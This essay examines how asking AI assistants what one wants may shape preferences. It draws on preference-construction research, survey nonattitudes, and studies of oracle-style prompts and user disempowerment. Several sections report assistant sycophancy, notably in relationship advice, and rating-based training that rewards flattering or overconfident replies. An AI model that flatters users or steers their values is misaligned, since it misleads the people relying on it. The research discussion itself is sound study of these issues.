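# Asking AI assistants to state our preferences, and what this does to our values

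## Stating a preference, and asking an assistant to state it

People sometimes ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to tell them what they want, which option suits them, what their goals should be, or how to put a feeling into words. Suppose someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner wants to stay where they live now. After going back and forth for a week, the person describes the situation to an assistant and asks, "What do I really want?"

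Answering that question means articulating a preference, that is, putting into words, for oneself or for others, what one wants, likes, aims at or values. People usually do this themselves, though often with somebody listening. In delegated articulation, a person has an assistant infer, word or choose the statement for them. Whether this changes what people go on to want depends partly on what a preference is and partly on what the assistant can base its statement on.

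### What "want" covers

The word "want" covers several things. The person with the job offer may have tastes, which are simple likings, such as for big cities or a short walk to work. A preference ranks particular options, such as moving above staying. A goal is a result the person is working towards, such as paying off a debt. A value is a general aim, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across many situations. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, arrange wants in similar layers, from passing urges through goals and a person's sense of identity up to values. They also cite research showing that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. So an apparent preference for the new job may be mostly the goal of paying off the debt, which a raise from the current employer would serve just as well.

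Knowing someone's values is not enough to know their preference either. Two people can both care about achievement and the people close to them, yet disagree about the job because they weigh these values differently. Value priorities are the relative importance a person gives to different values at a given moment, and they may change after a bad week at work.

People's stated preferences, or what they say they want, can differ from their revealed preferences, or what their choices indicate they want. Someone may say that family comes first but have worked through the last three holidays. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this gap in people's judgments of AI replies. Their 1,396 participants had said how much each of seven qualities, such as being factual, mattered to them, and had then rated actual replies. Length and formatting, which were not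 mentioned in the survey, tracked the ratings at least as closely as the researchers' text measures of the named qualities did. The statements were not necessarily empty, though, since people who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings. An assistant may therefore learn more from a specific complaint than from a declared principle. In the case of the job offer, there is little revealed evidence anyway, because the person has not chosen yet and their earlier choices were between other things.

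### Infer it, word it, choose it

People can ask an assistant to infer a preference from what it knows about them ("What do I really want?"), to put one into words ("Help me tell my partner how I feel"), or to choose for them ("Should I take the job?"). *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts of each sort, including "Why do I keep procrastinating?", "Write a text telling her I can't make it" and "What should my fitness goals be?" It pairs each with a version that leaves the judgment to the user. For example, the user might ask for ways to identify fitness goals, or for help improving a draft text that already contains what they mean to convey. A response is oracular, in the paper's sense, if it supplies the interpretation, judgment, decision or script itself when it could have helped the user reach one.

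These requests are harder to tell apart in a conversation than in theory. Suppose a person who has not worked out how they feel asks only for help wording a message to their partner. The assistant has to put some feeling into the message, so it also ends up interpreting the person's state of mind. If it writes "I'm excited about this, but I'm scared of what it would do to us", it has already assumed that the person is excited. That sentence is a suggestion, meaning wording or an option that the assistant offers and the person may adopt.

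### Where the assistant's answer comes from

An assistant of this kind runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model writes the reply a piece at a time, continuing from the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and, in many products, notes saved from earlier conversations. It has no other information about this particular person. If they never mention that they dread their present manager, the assistant can only guess that they do.

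Saved notes narrow the gap, though not always in a way the user would recognise. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, ran scripted chats in which a user getting help with a task such as organising a garage mentioned that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The five models recorded the remark in their memory notes in 78 to 100% of episodes, and a comment from one context became a general trait. Cahyono also gave the models a memory containing the line "Prefers short, simple answers" and asked them about twenty choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to fly or take the train with two young children. Depending on the model, 3 to 38% of replies picked an option without setting out the trade-off, against 0 to 3% when the memory held only the facts of the case. A preference about the length of replies therefore also affected whether the models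 left the choice to the user.

An assistant that acts on its own conclusions about a user goes a step further than one that acts on what the user has said. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over time, gave the models questionnaire answers and summaries of earlier conversations, and instructed them not to speculate further about the participant. A user who asks "What do I really want?" is asking for the speculation that those instructions ruled out.

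Models use patterns from training to fill in whatever the conversation and the notes leave open. In *LUCid* (2026), a test of personalisation, models received questions whose answers depend on where the user lives, with no information about the user. They consistently answered from a US or Western standpoint, without flagging the assumption or asking. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's replies vary with a user's apparent politics, reviews evidence that models infer people's backgrounds from small signs in a prompt and often fall back on stereotypes when the case is ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues add that models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to commit to an answer. So the person with the job offer may get back something like the usual story about ambitious people with reluctant partners, with their own details added. If the same few systems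 fill gaps in similar ways for many people, the result could be homogenization, in which people's statements, choices or values become more alike.

Training on people's ratings also biases the assistant's replies. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, a separate model learns to predict those marks, and developers adjust the assistant's model so that its replies score highly. The assistant therefore picks up whatever raters reward. According to the research that Chen and colleagues gather, raters prefer replies that agree with them and take assertive replies to be more factual than they are. This can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. If the person has described the new job at length and the partner's objections in half a line, "It sounds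 as if you already know" may well score better than "I can't tell from this", because it is agreeable and decisive.

### Preferences that exist and preferences that people construct

All of this assumes that the person has a preference that the assistant could find or miss. Some evidence supports this. When people toss a coin to make a decision, they react to how it lands, and studies that Cheng and colleagues cite indicate that the reaction reflects what they already wanted.

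The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that many preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them while answering a question, so they depend on how the question is asked. He illustrates this with an old joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, like someone reading their own temperature with some error. The second calls them as they are, like someone who knows the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which is how Slovic sees constructed preferences.

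The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with the same or nearly the same expected value, which is the average a bet would pay over many plays. One pair was this:

| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 0.99 chance of $4 | 0.01 chance of $1 | 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 |
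| $ bet | 0.33 chance of $16 | 0.67 chance of $2 | 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 |

The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the one they would rather play. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, call this requirement procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should give the same order. Yet 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

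Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that because a price is a sum of money, a person pricing a bet starts from the amount to win, here $16, and marks it down for the odds, usually by too little. The starting figure acts as an anchor, a value or answer that a person sees first and that pulls their later answer toward it. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting figure, and the near-certainty of winning counts for more. One student explained that the value of the $ bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

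Indifference does not seem to explain the reversals, because the students had also marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and those marks were as high when they reversed as when they did not. Reversals also persisted when students had money at stake and so more reason to be careful. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran 14 more students one by one, with real winnings, reminders of earlier answers and a chance to revise, and 11 of them still reversed at least some of the time. In one interview transcript, a student had three times chosen a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600, but in the final round of pricing he valued the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. Someone who stands by those answers will buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the bet he prefers, sell that one for 400, and end up 150 points poorer with no bet played. Of the 11 students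 who reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing an argument of this kind. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

Economists were slow to accept the result. Slovic recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, designed a study to address them all, and found the reversals again. Experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences. An experimental market with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency finally removed the effect. This is a serious qualification, because it suggests that people can settle into a consistent ranking when they are repeatedly corrected. But it offers little help to the person with the job offer, who faces the choice once and will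 not get feedback for years.

The effect also appears outside betting. In an experiment that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade, and 41% of them reversed in this way. Choosing seems to make people look for a reason they can defend, and clean air gives them a nobler one, while pricing makes them think of what computers cost. Slovic includes jobs, careers and homes among the options for which people construct their preferences. In a decision about a job, "Would you rather move or stay?" could prompt a reason one could give to one's partner, while "How much more would they have to pay you?" could put the salary first, and the two answers might not agree. Kanwal and Tran conclude from findings like these that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. Work on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice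 that a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made, also raises the possibility that people build on answers they never gave.

### Having no view until someone asks

In the extreme case, people who have no view still state one when asked. In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented. A third of the sample took sides, according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research on survey answers with no real opinion behind them. When the *Washington Post* repeated the question in 1995, it added that President Clinton favoured repeal. This time 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats agreeing with Clinton and Republicans disagreeing, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017). *Fictitious issues revisited*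 (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on policies that do not exist.

Such answers are not always random. When asked about an obscure Monetary Control Act, many Americans seem to have reasoned that they opposed inflation, that the act sounded like a measure against it, and that they must therefore support the act. Their attitude to inflation was real, but they applied it to a bank regulation act that they knew only by name. An assistant that infers what someone wants from a general trait and a few cues reasons in much the same way, and can go wrong at the same step.

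The form of the question also matters. When one American survey asked people to place themselves between liberal and conservative, 4.7% answered "don't know" if the interviewer did not mention that option, and 22.4% if the interviewer did. If an assistant never offers "you may not have decided yet" as a possible answer, users will presumably give that answer less often than it is true. But people who have not decided may still have attitudes. In the survey data that Smith reviews, a third to a half of the people who declined to take a side were torn between the alternatives. The person with the job offer is surely one of these, with plenty of reasons but no ranking of the options.

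Researchers disagree about how common the empty cases are. The political scientist Philip Converse found that Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960 gave such inconsistent answers that many of them must have been guessing. Critics blamed the questions instead. Smith concludes that attitudes lie on a continuum from nonexistent to firmly settled, and Ghafouri and colleagues arrange preferences in much the same way. They say a genuine preference tends to stay stable over time and when the question is reworded, to predict what the person does, and to fit with their related attitudes. A taste for quiet streets might pass all these tests, while a stated wish to move might change within days.

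An assistant states the preference about quiet streets correctly if it matches what the person already prefers, but the person may have no fixed preference about the move. Slovic quotes a proposal he made with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should work less like archaeologists uncovering something and more like architects building something defensible. On this view, truth lies in the process rather than the outcome. He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that doctors who help patients decide on treatment are helping to construct the patients' preferences, and should do so knowingly and without dominating.

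One obvious test is endorsement, which means that a person, on reflection, accepts a preference or value as their own. But the person reflects after reading the assistant's answer, which may have helped to produce the acceptance. Philosophers disagree over whether anyone but the person can settle whether the preference is theirs. Suppose the person with the job offer reads "You want to go, and you are afraid to say so", thinks it over and agrees. Has the assistant found out what they wanted, or has it helped to make them want it? If it helped to make them want it, what would it mean for the assistant to have got it right?

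## How often people hand these questions to an assistant

How much this matters depends partly on how many people ask an assistant such questions. Nobody has counted them exactly. Researchers have counted requests for advice and requests worded in certain ways, but these include questions that aren't about the person's own wishes, such as whether to show a mole to a doctor. Some of the counts are large, and two studies examine the difference between asking for help with a judgment and asking for the judgment itself.

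### How much chatbot use is life advice

About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee shared with *The New York Times*. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report of 29 November. OpenAI did not release the document, so outsiders cannot check what its researchers counted as life advice. The newspaper's story follows a hedge-fund worker in his late twenties who uses chatbots to polish his dating profile and interpret messages from his dates, and uploads transcripts of the dates to Claude for analysis.

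Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a lower figure along with its method. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a million conversations from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, then picked out about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of this group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

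The gap between 6% and 15% probably reflects differences in the products and definitions more than differences in the users. Many people use Claude mainly for programming, which lowers the share of everything else. Anthropic's classifier was also meant to detect questions like "Should I take the job?" and might miss "Help me tell my partner how I feel", which is a request for wording rather than a course of action.

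About 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The rest may have had support they didn't mention, but some told Claude they were using AI because they could not find or afford a professional. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude hears only one side. People also objected to Claude's replies more often in relationship conversations, and sycophancy was twice as common where people objected (18% against 9%). A later model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, in a test built from conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic. The person with the job offer would be asking about both a career and a relationship, and an assistant would be more likely to flatter them about the relationship.

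### Asking for a judgment, or for help with one

Cheng and colleagues built a typology that separates users who want options from users who want a decision, which neither company's figure does. They started from nine roles that other researchers had identified in relationship advice, generalised them to other subjects, and read batches of 100 real prompts until they found no new roles. They ended with four tasks, each with an oracle role, in which the user asks for the answer itself, and a non-oracle role, in which the user asks for material to work with.

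| What the user is doing | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding themselves or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
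| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist: "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Draft an email asking my professor for an extension because I am sick." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

Delegated articulation falls mostly under the Interpreter, Decision-maker and Ghost-writer roles, but these roles also cover other requests. Someone who asks whether a text means that "she is upset" is asking about another person's feelings, and an email about an extension has little to do with anyone's values. The typology is also narrower than delegated articulation in one respect, because Cheng and colleagues left out messages in which people only confide something, such as "I am feeling sad". Some of those people were surely hoping for advice, but the prompt alone does not show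 it.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each prompt to one of the eight roles or to a ninth category for everything else, such as coding and factual questions. Two experts independently labelled 219 prompts to check its work. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, and is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.67 between the two experts, and 0.71 and 0.65 between the model and each expert. Labels matched more than 70% of the time, compared with 11% for random labelling. The model therefore did about as well as a second expert, on a task where experts often disagree about which role dominates a message. One expert also checked 100 prompts that the model had labelled irrelevant and agreed about 98 of them.

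### Public logs and donated histories

Cheng and colleagues first labelled prompts from two public collections. WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, and keeping only the personal or subjective prompts in English left 60,376. ThoughtTrace, from 2026, holds 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people who also gave their age, gender and education. The eight roles covered 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts.

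In both collections, more than 90% of prompts about understanding someone or judging somebody's conduct asked for the verdict. Prompts were more evenly divided when people wanted to know what to do (44% and 45% asked for the decision) or wanted help with writing (56% and 52% asked for the text). Some of the 90% reflects how people ordinarily phrase such questions. Hardly anyone shows a friend a message and asks for a few ways it could be interpreted; they ask what it means, and then argue with the answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that the labels, which describe how people word their questions, do not show what people do with the replies.

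People who agree to publish their conversations may not be typical, and WildChat has too many heavy users. To get closer to private use, the researchers built a tool where people could upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories. It labelled the messages, showed the donors charts of their own use, and sent the researchers only the labels. They recruited through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Of 932 people who began the survey, 139 regularly used one of the two assistants for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations, and 52 of those finished the study. They donated 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

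The share of oracle prompts among the donors' personal questions rose steadily. Its correlation with time was 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise and 0 no trend. The correlation measures how steady the rise was, not how large. Interpreter prompts (0.92) and Decision-maker prompts (0.72) became more common, while Strategist prompts, which ask for options, became rarer (−0.63).

The evidence for a rise is weaker when oracle prompts are measured as a share of all messages, including those about code and recipes. That share went from 7.3% in the first three months to 13.0% in the last, but the rise was less regular, and chance alone could produce it about one time in nine. The starting figure is also unreliable, because it represents six prompts among 82 messages from three people, whereas all 52 donors contributed to the 23,714 messages of the last period. The WildChat evidence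 weakens too. Interpreter and Evaluator prompts rose and Strategist prompts fell as shares of personal questions, but only the rise in Interpreter prompts remains statistically significant when measured against all prompts. The donors certainly sent more oracle prompts over time, but they also sent more of nearly every other kind. Both the models and the people using them changed over these years, and the effects of these changes cannot be separated using logs.

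There is more data for the last two years of donations. Over that period, the odds that a message asked for a decision rose by about 35% a year for work or learning but showed no clear change for relationships. Requests for an evaluation rose in both areas. Requests to write something fell in both, and in relationships their odds dropped by more than half each year. These donors seem to have been asking the assistant less often to write their messages and more often to judge their situations, although with 52 people, a few heavy users could account for much of the change.

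In ThoughtTrace, people under 34 sent a higher share of oracle prompts, which ask for a verdict, than people over 34, and men sent a higher share than women. Both differences held after controlling for education, frequency of AI use and subject. Among the donors, oracle use also fell with age, by about two percentage points per standard deviation, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

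### What donors believed about their own use

Before uploading anything, the donors ranked the ways they had used AI over the past six months, choosing among phrases such as "Decide what I should do" and "Help me think through possible options or next steps". Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Guessing among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers, so the donors knew only a little about their habits.

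Donors tended to underestimate how often they asked the assistant to decide. As a group, they ranked this role fourth, but it came first in the logs. They ranked asking for help to gather considerations and make a judgment second, but it came second to last in the logs. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common, the donor left it out or ranked it near the bottom 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the other roles. Perhaps people remember using AI the way they would like to use it. Some of the mismatch could also have arisen if the comparison included messages older than the six months the survey asked about.

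One donor's comment, "Right now I just type what comes to my head," suggests a more ordinary explanation. Someone who types "what should I do about my sister" may want options, get a decision, and remember the exchange as thinking the matter through. The reasons donors gave for turning to AI are consistent with this. The most common were that it is available when they need it (81%) and faster or easier than asking a person (65%), though 58% also said that it feels less judgmental.

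The charts surprised 35 of the 52 donors. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" The most common resolution afterwards was to rely on AI less for answers, although most donors wanted an assistant to balance direction with help in reaching their own conclusion, or to favor the help. All but one of the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, but their agreement is limited evidence that it was. They were accepting a language model's account of what they were like, in categories such as "Tell me what to think or do", and two experts applying the underlying categories would have disagreed about a fair number of the labels. The donors did see examples from their own conversations next to the charts.

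### Two tests of why people ask

If people ask an AI for verdicts because of what they believe about AI, they should ask for fewer when they think they are talking to a human. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 520 people, each of whom spent six to eight turns discussing a decision they were unsure about, such as a job offer, an apology or a friend they had lost touch with. The researchers told 266 participants, chosen at random, that they were talking to an AI, and told the other 254 that they were talking to another participant. Both groups were actually talking to the same three models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for the second group the models posed as a human and their replies arrived after realistic delays.

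Oracle prompts made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. Requests for a decision accounted for most of the difference. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the 68 people, more than a quarter of the human-partner group, who did not believe their partner was human.

The difference appeared only after the partner had begun to answer. In their first messages, before any reply could influence them, people asked for a verdict 29.7% of the time with the AI and 26.4% of the time with the supposed human, a gap that chance could easily explain. If beliefs about AI were the main cause, the difference should have shown in those first messages. A model answering as itself also writes differently from a model pretending to be a stranger on Prolific, so the experiment may have measured the effect of the replies at least as much as the effect of the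 label. Within the AI group, people who had described AI beforehand with warmer metaphors were more likely to send at least one oracle prompt, but the experiment did not assign the metaphors, and something else about these people may explain both.

Participants also reported which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Those who sent at least one oracle prompt changed their leaning more on average than those who sent none (1.16 versus 0.89). They may have been less decided to begin with, and asked for that reason. People's leanings changed by almost the same amount whether their partner was supposedly an AI or a human.

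The second test looked at the replies directly. In an earlier experiment, 1,015 people had talked regularly for three weeks with one of three randomly assigned chatbots, which either affirmed them (the sycophantic chatbot), challenged them (the challenging one) or did neither (the balanced one). Cheng and colleagues labelled the 95,405 messages and found oracle prompts in 5.4% of those sent to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% for the challenging one and 4.4% for the balanced one. The challenging chatbot therefore drew requests for verdicts about as often as the sycophantic one. Both took sides, and a separate check found their replies more oracular than the balanced chatbot's.

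People with the sycophantic chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others, while people with the challenging one increasingly asked it to judge conduct. The overall share of oracle prompts rose over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot (a correlation of 0.62 with time) and, less certainly, with the challenging one (0.55). The balanced group's correlation of 0.40 was not statistically significant, but it is close enough to the others that a rise can't be ruled out. The effects are small, at about one extra oracle prompt per hundred messages. But the chatbots were assigned at random, so this is the better evidence that how an assistant answers changes what people ask it next. It also gave the researchers a reason to try making models answer less like oracles.

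### Delegated values and delegated actions

Oracle prompts include trivial questions, such as how to spend an evening, as well as serious ones, such as whether to divorce. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the more serious cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They say a conversation disempowers a user if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that are not true to their own values, or leads them to act against those values.

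A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion. Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user delegates moral judgments, and the understanding of their own values, to the assistant. Action distortion potential arises when a user largely hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to an estranged brother. A third kind concerns false beliefs. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. For value judgments, a user who occasionally asks for an opinion on values counts as mild, one who regularly makes requests like "tell me if I'm a good person" as moderate, and one who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance" as severe. For actions, the scale runs from asking "should I send this now?" to handing over many decisions in several areas of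 life. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, though this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of the first kind and 17,000 of the second daily. The moderate column is more relevant to the person with the job offer, who is unlikely to leave every decision to an assistant but may well ask it several times what to do.

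Counting all three kinds together, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. When users delegated value judgments, they mostly wanted verdicts on people in their lives, on their own behaviour, and on whether a relationship could work. When they delegated actions, they most often had the assistant write a complete script for a personal message. Relationships were the most common subject, followed by career matters. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, seldom argued with them, and often answered a draft with a word like "perfect".

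Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects does not explain the whole increase. But people choose when to rate a conversation. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will complain about broken code, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample. The rise also roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and the donated histories do not establish it either, because they contain little data from their early months.

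### Regret, ratings and the wish to defer

A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a patient who relies on a doctor both for treatment and for an understanding of their own illness. The doctor has the power to override what the patient wants, but may not use it. Similarly, a man who asks Claude to write to his brother may know exactly what he feels but be bad at writing letters. If the letter matches his feelings, he has delegated the wording and lost nothing he values. The grades measure whether he delegated, so they would be the same if the letter misrepresented his feelings.

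The researchers looked for evidence of actual harm in the conversations themselves, such as users saying they regretted what they had done. They found signs of actualized action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and had then come back unhappy. The summary includes the phrases "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a person reject what they had asked an assistant to put into words for them.

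These phrases need some care, however. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. Claude wrote the summary, and its quotations are meant to illustrate what users said, not reproduce it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance on the same analysis tool, warns that such descriptions are interpretations and sometimes "assume the worst". On the other hand, the count leaves out everyone who regretted a message but didn't tell Claude, and everyone who never noticed that the message wasn't what they meant. The study found no confirmed case of distorted value judgment in the main sample, but people would be least likely to notice and report this kind of change. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a probable lower bound.

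Users did not seem to mind at the time. Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or made value judgments against their own values, but that is nearly true by definition, since regret was one of the signs.

One explanation for the higher ratings implies a problem in training. If raters reward replies that tell them what to do, models will learn to give such replies. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with a preference model, which stands in for raters during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had the preference model pick the best answer from larger and larger groups. Disempowering replies became neither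 much more nor much less common as the groups grew. That preference model was not favoring such replies, but it was doing little to discourage them, although the grader that identified them was inconsistent.

Sharma and colleagues also allow for the other explanation, that many people simply want to defer. People let doctors, spouses and older colleagues decide things for them, and are often still glad of it later. A person who has agonised for a week over a job offer might reasonably prefer a firm answer to another list of considerations, and still prefer it years later. If so, an assistant that refuses to give one would be overriding a wish the person endorses.

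A thumbs up doesn't show which of these cases applies. Users give it in the moment and for a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that handed the question back. Cheng and colleagues' donors at least looked at a record of what they had been doing before they said how their use of AI compared with what they would ideally want. Of these donors, 25 said it was about right, 23 said too much and 4 said too little.

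## How well a model can work out what a person wants

People may welcome an assistant's account of what they want even if it is wrong. To check its accuracy, most researchers compare it with the person's later choices. By that test, models do better than chance and often better than the person's own written description, but much of their success comes from knowing what people in general choose.

### Stating preferences or showing choices

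Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of telling an AI agent what one wants. Their 267 participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. One pair came up again in the second half of the experiment with prizes ten times as large:

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 25% chance of $3.85, 75% chance of $1.90 | 50% chance of $4.70, 50% chance of $0.80 |
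| Second round | 25% chance of $38.50, 75% chance of $19.00 | 50% chance of $47.00, 50% chance of $8.00 |

Lottery B pays more on average ($2.75 against $2.39 in the first round), but half the time it pays only 80 cents. Either choice is reasonable, depending on how much a person minds the low payout.

Participants then wrote instructions, in their own words, for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while they wrote, and they had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Their bonus might depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices twice, once from the person's earlier choices and once from the instructions alone.

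The agent that saw the person's earlier choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent that saw their instructions was right 71% of the time. But an agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, because people tend to agree about many of these lotteries. Seeing the choices added nine percentage points, and seeing the instructions added six. An agent that saw only two past choices matched the one that saw the instructions.

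Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them, and only 56% picked the one that predicted them better, barely above chance. In an April version of the paper, with 147 participants, 85% picked the agent they believed to be at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. Those who trusted their own instructions expected the agent using them to be ahead by about 7 points, but it was behind by about 4. When explaining their choice, 77% mentioned the AI's ability and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate, which turned out to matter more.

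The April version also shows which participants lost most by writing instructions instead of letting a model use their past choices. Some of the lotteries test for a well-known inconsistency. Suppose someone prefers $3 for certain to an 80% chance of $4. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they should still prefer the $3, but many people switch to the $4. About three quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this kind, and the more they showed, the harder they were to predict by either method. For the quarter who showed none, instructions worked as well as past choices. So people can describe their preferences adequately only when those preferences follow a simple rule.

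### When the AI writes the instructions

Ellis and Huang also tested a third agent, which comes closest to the case of an AI stating a person's preferences for them. This agent followed instructions that Claude wrote in the person's place, and its predictions were right 73% of the time, compared with 71% for an agent that followed the person's own instructions. Over 13 lotteries, that is about one extra correct prediction for every four people. In this case, a model put people's preferences into words slightly better than they did themselves.

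Claude saw only the person's 13 earlier choices and the task instructions that participants had received. It had not talked to the person or read what they wrote, and it knew nothing about their finances or reasons. Participants saw the same list of choices and could also remember making them, so Claude's advantage was in turning the choices into a usable description. In the April data, people's instructions reproduced only 69% of the choices they had just made, so many of the descriptions did not fit even the choices shown on the screen.

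The quality of Claude's descriptions seems to have mattered more than any tendency for Claude to write in a way that suits Claude as a reader. When the researchers reran the April analysis with GPT-5.4, the instructions it wrote were no better than people's own, but Claude's instructions were again better than people's own when GPT-5.4 followed them. The rerun also limits the result to one model on one task, and another assistant might not have managed it.

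The comparison is very different from asking "What do I really want?" The person with the job offer has no list of 13 similar offers, half of them accepted, for a model to summarise. If they ask an assistant to state their preference, it will usually work from their own description, which did worse in the comparison.

### Whether predicting a choice is knowing a want

All these figures measure how often an agent picks what the person later picks, which is not the same as knowing what they want, if only because people make mistakes. In one of the easy questions, the first lottery paid $3 or $1, and the second paid $4 or $2 with better odds of the larger prize. The second is better for anyone who wants money. If a tired participant takes the first anyway, an agent that predicted the slip scores higher than one that chose the better lottery for them.

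A choice also doesn't show which feature of the option the person was responding to. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student chose Brown for its small classes and not because it comes first in the alphabet, but the choice fits both explanations. To infer a preference from behaviour, an agent has to separate it from habit, impulse, constraint and accident, and predicting similar choices well does not show that it has done so. Two agents could also predict very well and still learn opposite preferences. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's betting experiments, an agent trained on the students' choices would learn that they preferred the safe bet, and one trained on the prices they named would learn that they preferred the long shot.

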